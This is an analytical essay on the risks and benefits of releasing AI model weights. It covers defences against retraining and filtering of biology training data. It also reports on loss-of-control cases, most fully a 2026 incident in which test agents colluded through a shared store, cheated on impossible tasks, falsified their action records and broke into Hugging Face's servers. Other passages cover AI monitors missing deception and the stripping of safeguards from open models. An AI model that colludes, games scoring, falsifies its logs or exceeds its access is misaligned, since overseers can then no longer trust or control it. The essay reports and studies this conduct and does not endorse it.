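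Despite the special defences, at least one kind of tampering produced a score above 0.74 in every one of the 21 models. Most of the models had no more than 8 billion weights, though further tests covered models of 32 and 70 billion. Hossain and colleagues also explain why earlier claims looked better. Developers often report that their defence withstands thousands of steps of hostile training, where each step is a small update to the weights. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only a few hundred steps.

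### Filtering the training data

A different approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. A model trained to withhold knowledge still has it in its weights. If the model was never trained on the relevant texts, an attacker has to teach it the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on the same general text with and without material related to biological threats.

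The researchers filtered the text in two stages. First, a program searched every document for listed biological terms and kept those with fewer than two matches, which were more than 90% of the total. A small language model, trained on examples that experts had labelled, could then classify the remaining documents so that harmless biology was kept. The strictest version of the filter skipped this second stage and removed every document with two or more matches, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

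O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions that serve as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge, dropping any that a model could guess from the answer options alone. On a stricter version of the test, in which the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

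The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted for the full 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models whose defences were added later. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't weaken this resistance either, although it quickly undid one of the defences added after training. This matters because developers often fine-tune open models and can damage safeguards by accident.

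O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and a group that could run it for that long could probably run it for longer. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing time. The scientific text they used came from a research project that had spent over $200,000 on its data and tests, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to collect. That would slow an amateur much more than a state laboratory, which has its own experts and documents.

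Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing information at the time of use, because a filtered model can still work with a document that a user pastes in or a search tool finds. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous material, largely prevented this. But every combination of defences they tested failed when they both retrained the model and gave it the text.

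They offer the partial reply that a person who can find the right document can also read it without a model. This is convincing for a simple fact but weaker for a long technical paper, because a novice may need a model to explain the paper and work out why an attempt failed. Filtering therefore protects best against users who don't know what to look for, and it becomes less useful as agents get better at searching for information themselves.

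There is little evidence about how well filtering works near the frontier. Beam has about 73 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and Reflection trained it on about 43 times as much text. A larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from general biology, or lose useful abilities that the small models never had. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that partial filtering achieves little. OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology collections, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as they would have expected without the reduction. The remaining half probably taught it much the same things.

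Developers of open models have also been slow to adopt the method. Reflection AI filtered Beam's training data for personal information and sexual content, and wrote that filters for particular harms would come in future. This weakens its case for release, since filtering is the only safeguard in these studies that withstood prolonged retraining. Developers must decide to filter before the most expensive stage of training, so they can't add this safeguard afterwards.

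### Zuckerberg's reply

In his August essay for Meta, Mark Zuckerberg calls for humility about biological risk because there are few precedents. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this "has rarely become a significant issue", perhaps because such attacks offer less financial reward than cyberattacks. He wants AI companies to keep reducing the risk in their models, but expects physical materials to be easier for governments to control than the spread of knowledge. He also wants regulators to approve new treatments faster.

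The rarity of past biological attacks is evidence that few people are both willing and able to carry one out, but it can't rule out a serious risk. If the chance of a catastrophic attack were 3% each year, there would still be about a one in five chance of seeing none in 50 years (0.97^50 ≈ 0.22). Fifty years without such an attack is therefore weak evidence for distinguishing a yearly risk of 3% from one of 0.1%, even though the higher risk implies far more expected deaths.

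It also matters why attacks have been rare. If the main reason is that few people want to kill at random, better models change little. If some people wanted to attack but lacked the skill, a model that supplies it could end the period of safety that Zuckerberg relies on. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports him for the models of 2025, since about 95% of novices failed whether or not they used a model. It offers much less reassurance about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and can better judge a model's advice.

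Zuckerberg says that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". That policy is workable for a closed model but not for one that people have already downloaded. Waiting for examples is also a poor plan because the first harmful example might be a pandemic.

His argument about materials is stronger. Controls on dangerous materials work whichever model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none. Participants in the laboratory trial received their materials and equipment from the organisers, so a real novice would face obstacles that the trial left out. Governments would have good reason to strengthen these controls even if nobody published another open model.

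However, controlling materials partly depends on controlling knowledge. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and a capable model might help a customer get past the screening. Reflection AI tested this without ordering any DNA. Kimi K3 did best of the 13 open models, with an average score of 46%, and Beam scored 28%. The test had only ten tasks and used local screening software, so the scores don't measure how often a real supplier would be fooled. They do suggest that governments should test materials controls against the open models people can already download, and that suppliers will have to keep improving their screening as those models improve.

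## Loss of control once weights are public

Hackers and bioterrorists can misuse models, but a model can also do harm that nobody asked for, such as when an agent breaks into someone's computers to finish its task. People have lost control of a model when they can no longer stop or correct it. Publishing weights could make this more likely in several ways. A model might turn out to behave harmfully after release, when nobody can recall it, or people might deliberately run agents without supervision. Published models might also help rivals catch up, which would make agreements to slow AI development harder to keep.

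### A faulty model that nobody can recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded from Hugging Face over three million times a month. If someone found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could not replace the copies already in use.

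Such a fault would do lasting harm only if testers missed it before release and enough people kept running the faulty version afterwards, some of them unknowingly. Casper and colleagues point out that an open model often passes through many hands, and that anyone who modifies it can introduce harmful behaviour. A correction to the original doesn't reach these modified copies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that someone can build a downloaded model into an agent with access to tools, and pass the agent on, without the developer's knowledge.

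Nobody disputes that a release is irreversible, but there is only indirect evidence that a fault in a published model would cause serious harm. The GPT-4o episode shows that a leading developer's tests can miss a harmful fault. In evaluations, the open-weight GLM-5.3 disobeyed instructions and cheated. Such faults are more dangerous in an agent than in a chatbot, because an agent can take actions. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, so that developers can watch for unexpected behaviour while they can still change their plans. Staged release would catch faults that appear early, but not those that appear only after someone connects the model to new tools.

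### Agents that people run without oversight

A person who doesn't mind what an agent does may also remove its safeguards on purpose and leave it running. They would need a model that can work for long periods and a machine to run it on. The provider of a closed model might notice and cut them off.

Models without safeguards are in demand. Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable them. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that the security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose publishers called them "guardrail-free", with 22 million downloads in 30 days. ThreatDown sells protection against such threats, and the same person or program can download a model many times. Many users may want only a chatbot that never refuses. Removing safeguards is routine, but these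 figures don't measure how many people run unsupervised agents.

Besides refusals, Anthropic relies on training Claude to follow a set of principles, partly to prevent loss of control. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that such training offers little protection in an open model because others can fine-tune it away. If so, someone could fine-tune an open model that accepts correction until it no longer does.

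### How OpenAI lost control of closed models

The largest known case of agents escaping their developer's control involved closed models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

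OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. The test makers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some of those with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat and found they could leave messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

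Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they got the answer, so they tried to learn how the scoring worked. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to find this information there. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the records.

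About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, with some safeguards switched off for the test. Of 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR found one that refused to take part at all and three to six that considered alerting a human, but none did.

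OpenAI's own technical report shows that staff missed several warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over the software store, and shut it down |
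| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which then locked them out |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack, and it stopped the test |
| 23 July | OpenAI had shut down the family of research models and locked their weights, apart from one little-used version that it found six days later |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |

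Because OpenAI held the weights, it could shut down the models, remove the copies from its research systems and give investigators the agents' records. If it had published the weights, it could have done this only for its own copies. Other people could have kept running theirs, and investigators would have had no records of what those copies did.

But central access did not stop the attack. Hugging Face cut the agents off six days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate, and the models were shut down about eight weeks after the first warning. Many agents, including those coordinating the attack, had stopped at the same moment on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Keeping weights private lets a developer stop a model, but staff still have to notice that something is wrong and decide to act.

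According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta both disclosed similar failures, in which their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

### Whether many agents would check one another

In his August essay for Meta, Mark Zuckerberg applies his argument about balancing power between people to the control of AI. He wants as many people and businesses as possible to have agents that pursue different goals and so "check and compete with each other". He thinks having several frontier developers whose models have different values would strengthen this balance. He accepts that releasing capable models carries risks, but thinks it is most dangerous for leading labs to keep powerful models for themselves, because no other system could check them.

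Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of how widely people share AI instead of whether anyone can control it. The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thinks that models hacking real organisations during routine tests is a reason for more caution, not for giving everyone access faster. The column adds that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would deal with a harm that society can't recover and learn from, such as an engineered pandemic.

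The objection is right that distributing an agent nobody can control only creates more uncontrolled agents. Zuckerberg could answer that imperfect control of each agent is acceptable if others can contain the damage, much as a society copes with some dishonest people. This is reasonable for fraud, where a bank's agent may catch a thief's agent and the bank can often recover the money. It fails for a contagious virus, which better agents can't take back once it is spreading.

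How well agents check one another also depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitoring agent misses 20% of dangerous actions. If three monitors make mistakes independently, all three will miss the same action only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but if they are copies of one model and make identical mistakes, they will all miss the same 20%. Fine-tuned versions of one model would probably fall somewhere in between, even if they belonged to different people.

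The July incident is only a partial test of Zuckerberg's idea. The agents had one owner and similar goals, and OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate. Under those conditions they rarely restrained one another. One agent did veto another's plan to email a researcher asking for access to private data, and the other obeyed. GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined the research model in the attack, so having two different models did not prevent it, though both came from the same company.

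Hugging Face, which had different interests, did stop the attack. OpenAI credits Hugging Face's security team and its agents with detecting it, and says they had begun to contain and reconstruct it with open models before the two companies were in contact. This supports Zuckerberg's argument, since another owner with its own AI systems stopped the attack. But people were directing the response, and by then the attackers had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

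METR's own work revealed another weakness in using AI to monitor AI. The records were too long for three people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol agents analyse them, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents often accepted the point of view of the agent they were studying. One analysis did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code with a harmless-sounding description. METR saw no sign that the analysing agents were lying, but was not confident it would have noticed.

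Agents are therefore more likely to check one another when their owners have opposing interests and their models were developed separately. Open release helps by letting people choose models from many developers, but it can also reduce variety if many people adopt the same popular free model. Use of open models is already concentrated on those from a few Chinese developers. A million agents built on one model could provide less of a check than a hundred built on ten separately trained models.

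Zuckerberg also expects wide use to make agents follow their owners' wishes, because people won't trust an agent that works against them. Users will probably notice when an agent books the wrong flight or spends too much, but they are less likely to learn what it would do when a task is impossible and thousands of other agents are offering to help it cheat.

### Whether the greater danger is inside closed laboratories

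An AI system that helps build its successor may produce one that is better at building the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and many fear it could lead to a system nobody can control. danielms, who works at a company that serves open-weight models, calls it the biggest current danger from AI in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026). The post argues that governments should stop frontier development and can do so without banning open models.

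danielms argues that today's open models aren't intelligent enough, and can't work for long enough, to improve themselves. Developers behind the frontier could not use them for this anyway, because research and training need enormous computing power. The models that leading companies use internally are also far ahead of the open ones, and the gap is probably growing.

There is some evidence for this view. In November 2026 METR published an assessment, commissioned by Anthropic, of how much AI had sped up the company's research. According to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence, saying it might help competitors,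 so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Salvaggio is sceptical of such claims and notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

OpenAI and Anthropic want AI to do most of the work of developing better AI within about two years, according to *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026). People would mainly review reports and experimental results. Piper expects this to leave less and less room for human oversight.

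Zuckerberg concedes that self-improvement could defeat his balance of power. He imagines a system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. If everyone else's efficiency stayed the same, that system would need only about 1% of the world's computing power to outweigh all other systems combined (1 × 100 against 99). He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough computing power to stay competitive in self-improvement while using most of it for people's own goals. By his figures, having most of the computing power would not be enough unless those people also got most of the efficiency gain. Publishing the improved model's weights might pass on some of that gain, but it would also give everyone a system that could be hard to control.

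danielms makes a good case that self-improvement is more likely to begin inside a large closed lab than on a hobbyist's computer. But some publishers of open models, such as Meta and Amazon, also have enormous computing power, and could begin the process whether or not they publish the result. The argument also says little about unsupervised agents, which can do harm without improving themselves. If open models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, as AISI estimated in July, people could download a model as skilled as those in the Hugging Face attack between November 2026 and February 2027. It might take longer, because AISI measured the lag behind released models and the main attacker was an internal one. Someone with a single server also couldn't run thousands of agents for days. "Not the immediate problem" may therefore be true for only a few months.

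### Rivals and agreements to slow down

Support for slowing development grew during 2026. Platformer reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Meta's vice president of AI research, called on the American government to develop a framework for slowing the pace. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators inside the company and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, according to Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*.

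If AI developers agreed to slow down, the release of open models could make the agreement harder to keep. Suppose the leading closed developers stopped improving their models for a year while developers of open models continued at their present pace. If the open models started four months behind, they would catch up in four months and could be well ahead by the end of the year. The closed developers would lose customers and have a strong reason to resume. Developers outside the agreement could also build on every published model, and no government could take those models back.

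However, even a developer that keeps its models closed could undermine a pause if it stayed outside the agreement, so who joins may matter more than whether models are open. Some open models also learn from the outputs of closed ones, so a pause at the frontier could slow them too. Anyone who wanted to move past the frontier would still need the computing power to train a new model. Nobody has yet tried a general pause, so there is no direct evidence of how much open releases would weaken one.

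Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, thinks open weights could slow progress at the frontier instead. He proposes a law that would require companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Under that law, Anthropic would have had to publish Fable's weights on launch day. A company would likely earn much less from an expensive model if other hosts could immediately sell access to it.

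Others fear this loss of investment. Ball, a commentator, argued that open weights would remove the money needed to reach the frontier. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that free substitutes pose little threat if customers keep paying for the most capable models, and that if customers switch, the extra capability was not worth the price. So far customers have kept paying, and most spending still goes to closed models. But the open models they compete with have been months behind, and Gold's law would remove that delay. The law would also exempt models that companies use only internally, so it would encourage companies to keep their best models to themselves, which Zuckerberg considers the most dangerous outcome.

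Zuckerberg opposes most delays to American releases, writing that even a month could put American leadership at risk, though he accepts that taking longer may be safer when American developers are more than a few months ahead. He also calls a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" because competitors copy innovations quickly. If that is right, an American company that published its best model immediately would give much of this lead away to everyone, including Chinese developers. His argument for protecting the lead therefore supports delaying publication or publishing weaker models.

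### What outside researchers learn from published weights

METR's investigators could study OpenAI's agents only because the company invited them. They could not query the main research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident should also trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months. Anyone can query an open-weight model, examine its internals or retrain it without the developer's permission, though the weights alone don't show how training produced a fault.

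Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a release that let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Published weights also allowed Hossain and colleagues to run tampering tests, which no model fully withstood. A developer that tested only its own model in private would have had less reason to announce such a result.

Research on filtering training data, such as the study by O'Brien and colleagues, has been more encouraging. Casper and colleagues compare that study with other work and conclude that filtering can be durable when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but works less well for narrow topics or for tendencies such as producing abusive text. Filtering is therefore less promising as a way to prevent loss of control, because rule-breaking is more like a tendency than a field of knowledge.

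Much of this research addresses problems that open release itself creates, so it can't all count as a benefit of release. Researchers can also do some of it on closed models. Several of the tampering studies that Casper and colleagues cite used closed providers' fine-tuning services. Small models are often enough for this research, too. O'Brien and colleagues trained their own, so their experiment did not depend on the release of a near-frontier model.

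Small models are less useful for studying what happened at OpenAI, because they can't work for days or organise hundreds of other agents. With a strong open model, an outside group could give many agents impossible tasks inside a sealed network and see whether they cheat together. It could then repeat the experiment with agents built on a different model. The group would need a lot of computing power and better isolation than OpenAI had.

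## The argument that personal agents need open models

Some supporters of open release argue that the owner of a personal agent should be able to have their own copy of the model that reads their private information. This argument does not depend on whether defenders can keep up with attackers. Meta drew attention to it on 10 August 2026, when it published Mark Zuckerberg's essay and the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a home computer.

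### The argument in five steps

In the full version below, "agentic" means good at working as an agent.

1. A useful personal agent needs deep access to its owner's personal context.
2. Whoever runs the model can see that context, use it or be compelled to hand it over, and can steer what the agent does.
3. People are entitled to an agent over which nobody else has this power.
4. Only a model that people can download and run secures this.
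5. Developers should therefore release capable agentic models openly.

Few people dispute that a useful agent needs deep access. Meta wrote in its announcement of Glimmer, reprinted by IT-Online, that an agent that manages a schedule, drafts messages and learns how someone works "needs deep access to personal context". Early users already grant this access. Danny John Kurian, an IT consultant in Bengaluru, lets an agent read his Gmail and vacuum particular rooms of his home, and is building a module to track the food in his kitchen, according to Mithun MK's *Your AI agent will run your errands*.

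Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, bases his argument on power. He compares people who use ChatGPT or Claude to tenants, and warns in Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* that "the landlord can change the terms anytime". Krikorian told Hendrix (2026), in *Why the AI Policy Debate Should Focus More on the Harness and Protocol Layers*, that he wanted seven billion artificial general intelligences instead of seven, so that each person has one on their side. He wants to be able to give his agent medical and other confidential information, knowing that nobody will use it for surveillance or profit.

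*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) makes the main scholarly case. Sayash Kapoor, who had posts at Princeton and Mozilla, also co-wrote the framework for marginal risk. The paper distinguishes a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one side, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker, who deals with both. A "platform agent" is a go-between that a technology company controls and uses for its own benefit. An "agent advocate" represents only its user. Kapoor and his co-authors expect platform agents to prevail by default because the big companies already have the users and the data, and have billions of dollars of investment to recover.

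They fear that such agents would be much better at manipulation than today's advertising, which relies on statistical guesses about huge numbers of people and rarely persuades any particular person. An agent with a close friend's knowledge of someone could tailor its persuasion to that person. They made this prediction before such agents were common. Krikorian cites some early evidence from a Princeton and University of Washington study, in which agents giving shopping advice tended to recommend sponsored products.

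None of these supporters fully endorses the argument. Kapoor and colleagues call open-weight models "likely essential" for agent advocates, but would also accept an agent that runs in an encrypted private cloud. Krikorian is content for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to keep working at the extreme frontier, as long as everyday use moves to open models that run locally.

### Meta's own personal agent

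Four weeks after releasing Glimmer, Meta launched a personal agent that runs on Meta's servers. It became available in the United States on 8 September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that can book travel, fill in forms and negotiate a lower bill, and that keeps working after its user closes the app. Each user gets a virtual machine (a walled-off part of a server that behaves like a separate computer) in Meta's cloud. The virtual machine stores the agent, the user's data and the passwords for connected services.

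A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine and checks everything Muse tries to send to the internet. It can allow an action, block it or ask the user. Users can let Muse read their email without letting it send any, and can see a record of what it has done. Meta says it doesn't share conversations with its advertising systems.

These controls restrict Muse more than they restrict Meta. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that Meta can use people's queries unless they opt out. Meta promised another version by the end of the year, Muse Confidential VM, in which only the user would hold the key to the encrypted machine, so that "not even Meta can access it". This implies that Meta could access the version it launched.

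Meta could also use Muse to steer purchases. The agent has no advertising and is free for most people, with subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month for heavy users. But Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, told Axios that the company was exploring ways to earn money from commerce. If a shop paid Meta for each sale, Meta would profit when Muse chose that shop. There is no evidence that Muse favours any shop in this way, but users would find it hard to tell if it did.

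Zuckerberg accepts much of the argument about power but does not conclude that people must hold the model themselves. In his August essay for Meta, he calls privacy a foundation of freedom and promises a "fully private mode" in which no service provider could see a user's information or give anyone else access. He compares it to encryption on WhatsApp. He defends open source in a separate part of the essay. Meta has a commercial reason to prefer private mode, because it can charge people who use its service more easily than people who run Glimmer at home.

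### Four interests in one argument

The demand for an agent that no one else has power over combines four interests. For example, someone might ask an agent to use their medical records to choose a health insurance policy and later to handle a claim.

| Interest | What the user wants | How a provider could fail the user |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Nobody else reads the records | A court orders the provider to hand them over |
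| Loyalty | The agent picks the best policy for the user | The agent favours an insurer that pays the provider |
| Continuity | The agent still works next year | The provider retires the model halfway through the claim |
| Adaptation | The user can change how the agent works | The provider does not let users train it to dispute claims |

Open weights protect a user's privacy only if the model runs on a machine that nobody else can look into, which rules out hosted copies. Some people can run Glimmer this way. At full precision it would need more than 55 gigabytes of memory, but Meta compressed it to under 20, so it fits on a computer with one powerful consumer graphics card.

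Many people who run their own agents control only the harness, the program that connects the model to tools. Krikorian runs an open-source harness called Hermes on a computer in his own rack, and told Hendrix it costs him about $1,500 a month. He thought moving the model from a remote data centre to his laptop might cut this to $50. His calendar and food diary therefore seem to go to someone else's model, even though he controls the harness that sends them. He doesn't let the agent send email or use his bank account.

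Even with a local model, an agent that reads Gmail works with messages Google already stores. Running the model at home stops another company from receiving those messages, and prevents any one company from combining someone's email with their health records, spending and private notes. This is a substantial privacy gain, but smaller than the phrase "local agent" may suggest.

### Whose side the agent takes

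Zuckerberg puts loyalty at the centre of his account of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He criticises other labs for using alignment to enforce their own values. He says, for example, that a leading model refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. In his essay for Meta, he writes that an agent should share "a person's goals and values, not our company's", within "important legal and safety boundaries". Meta would set those boundaries on its own service.

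A developer can't change a model that has already been downloaded, so an independent group can test one version for bias towards particular shops or political views, and users can keep running that version. With a closed service, the next update may make the test result out of date. Open models therefore help users make sure an agent is loyal to them, whether they run the model at home or use a trusted host.

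But a downloaded model can still be disloyal, because its weights contain the preferences it learned when its developer trained it. Glimmer, which Meta distilled from Muse Spark, may have picked up some of the larger model's preferences. Nobody can tell whom a model favours by reading its weights, and tests can miss a bias that appears only in unusual situations. Fine-tuning can correct a known bias, but few users would know how to look for one. Kapoor and colleagues concede that researchers are far from knowing how to ensure an agent's loyalty, whoever runs it. Outsiders may also turn a loyal agent against its user, for example with hidden instructions in an email.

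Companies that build agent advocates also need to make money. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such a company might start out serving its users and later build a platform agent instead. Open weights would help its users leave, because a competitor could offer an agent based on the same model.

An agent that fully shares its user's goals can also harm other people, since it would help a fraudster commit fraud. Zuckerberg's boundaries are meant to prevent this, but anyone who has the weights can remove them with further training. Open release therefore settles the dispute over the school letter by letting each user set the boundaries, including users with much worse aims.

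### Keeping and changing an agent

Kapoor and colleagues say one main reason to use open weights is that a company may reverse its strategy. A small firm can build a loyal agent on a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but they consider that "too fragile a foundation". An agent built on a downloaded model can keep working after the developer loses interest. The talk write-up *Own your AI agent* (2026) makes this point more modestly. It accepts that commercial services are often excellent, but aims to show people that they don't have to depend on them.

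A person who changes agents may miss the old agent's memory more than its model. After several years, an agent has stored information about its owner's habits, family and unfinished tasks, and a new agent has to start without it. Kapoor and colleagues expect this to make leaving a provider harder than leaving any website is today.

People can keep that memory without holding a model's weights. In *Your AI, Your Context*, Krikorian (2026) proposes that the web browser should store a person's identity, preferences and accumulated context. A website would need the user's permission to read any of this, much as it now needs permission to use a camera. The user could grant access once or permanently, and could connect whichever model they liked, including Claude, ChatGPT or a local copy of Llama. Simple or private tasks could go to a local model and harder ones to a cloud service. Mozilla has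 a stake in this design because it makes Firefox, though it wants other browsers to adopt the same standard. It has built an experimental version as a Firefox extension.

With such a system, someone whose provider withdrew a closed model could connect another and keep their history. The new model might follow old instructions differently, so having a downloaded copy of an open model still has some value. But that copy would gradually fall behind newer models, and its owner would probably want to replace it eventually.

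The harness matters for continuity too. The creator of OpenClaw, the open-source program that Kurian uses, joined OpenAI in February 2026, but a foundation took over the project and it remains open. Matteo Cellini, a newsletter writer, wanted that kind of independence for what he calls his second brain. In *My year with agents*, Cellini (2026) objects that the big labs' apps would make him depend on a closed harness as well as a closed model, and would leave the way he organises his work to a platform. He bought a Mac Mini to run OpenClaw, but OpenClaw kept crashing, and he then moved to Hermes. He says that installing it is quick but making it stable is not, and he doesn't recommend that everyone do the same.

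Of the four interests, the freedom to adapt an agent depends most directly on open weights, but it also depends on the licence. In 2025 Kapoor and colleagues expected Meta and Google to ban the use of their open models for agents that drew revenue away from the companies' platforms. Glimmer's permissive Apache 2.0 licence has no such ban. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed this licence as an improvement on the "janky" licences of Meta's Llama models.

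Most personal customisation doesn't require retraining, though. An agent usually reads a text file that describes its role, its values and the actions it must ask about first, and the user can rewrite that file in ordinary language. Changing the harness can also have a large effect. Krikorian says a good one makes the same model 10–20% better at programming tasks. Relatively few people will want to change a model's weights themselves, but small companies could do it for them.

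An agent that serves all four interests can still be of little use if other companies refuse to deal with it. The restaurant booking service Resy says it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. According to Techdirt, Meta, then called Facebook, sued a service that accessed its site on behalf of users, and an appeals court ruled for Facebook in 2016. Kapoor and colleagues want regulators to stop platforms from blocking agents, since open weights alone won't give an agent access.

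### Whether people need to hold the model

A critic can accept that personal agents give their providers power and still doubt that people are entitled to be free of it. Doctors and lawyers also hold secrets they could misuse, and society deals with this mostly by imposing duties on them and punishing violations. It could treat companies that run personal agents the same way. Kapoor and colleagues discuss several legal approaches, including outside audits, strict limits on the use of personal data, and a ban on platforms controlling agents in sensitive fields such as banking and health care.

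Supporters can reply that a lawyer owes each client a legal duty of loyalty, while the companies that run agents generally have no comparable duty. One company could also affect millions of people with a single update. Krikorian asks whether an agent should count as a fiduciary, someone the law obliges to act in another person's interest, but doesn't answer. Kapoor and colleagues add that depending on a self-interested go-between leaves people subject to its arbitrary power. On this view, the power is objectionable even if the company behaves well.

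The reply is convincing when the state is the threat, because a dissident cannot rely on a hostile government to enforce privacy law. It is weaker for someone in a country with good courts, who might reasonably choose a convenient service bound by strong legal duties over a computer they have to maintain. A right to run one's own agent would not oblige anyone to do so, but if most people prefer a service, good laws for services will protect more of them than published weights will.

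A different objection is that a downloadable model may not be the only way to give users privacy. Krikorian used Signal, the encrypted messaging service, to explain to Hendrix what he means by ownership. Signal runs the servers, but it cannot give the police anyone's messages because it cannot read them. If Meta's private mode worked equally well, users would have privacy without holding any weights.

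The comparison with messaging is imperfect because Signal's servers only have to pass on encrypted messages, while a model has to process readable text to answer it. To offer similar privacy, a provider would need a way to run the model on data the provider cannot see. Whether existing technology can do that reliably is a separate question.

Private mode would also leave two of the four interests, continuity and adaptation, unprotected. Meta could encrypt every conversation and still raise the price, change the model or close the service. The fear of losing privacy makes the argument persuasive, but continuity and adaptation are better reasons to want the weights themselves. An encrypted service may satisfy someone who cares only about privacy, as Kapoor and colleagues accept.

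Supporters of open weights reasonably answer that a company that promises privacy today can drop the promise after a change of management or under government pressure. If its model is also available for download, users can move to another host or run it themselves, which gives the company more reason to keep its word. This protects even people who never download anything. In October Meta published weights for Muse Spark, the model that powers Muse, so Muse's users already have some of this protection.

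### How capable the model has to be

The first three steps of the argument support a claim to a good enough agent, which may be well below the frontier. Turning a recipe into a shopping list or finding a free afternoon for the dentist does not require the world's best model. Mozilla found that open models can do the same jobs as closed ones when a task would take a person less than eight hours. For longer tasks, it estimated that open models lag by about 4.4 months. These estimates rest on METR's tests, which measure the length of task that a model completes half the time. Few people would trust an agent with their bank account at that success rate, but most errands take minutes, and models are more reliable on shorter tasks.

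That comparison covers the best open models, most of which are too large for a home computer. Meta says Glimmer performs strongly against models of similar size from Google and Alibaba, but this does not show how it compares with the large models behind commercial agents. So it is uncertain whether Glimmer is good enough for a demanding user. But Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer matched the frontier within a year, which suggests that any shortfall on ordinary errands will not last long.

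Zuckerberg's thought experiment about superintelligent lawyers suggests a reply. In a dispute, a good lawyer may not be enough if the other side has a better one. Likewise, when agents compete, the standard for a good enough agent rises as the other side's agents improve. Muse's launch offered similar examples, such as selling a car for more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a seller would accept $10,000 for a car and a buyer would pay up to $12,000. Equally skilled agents might agree on $11,000. If the buyer's agent is better and wins 65% of the $2,000 between them, the price falls to $10,700 and the seller gets $300 less.

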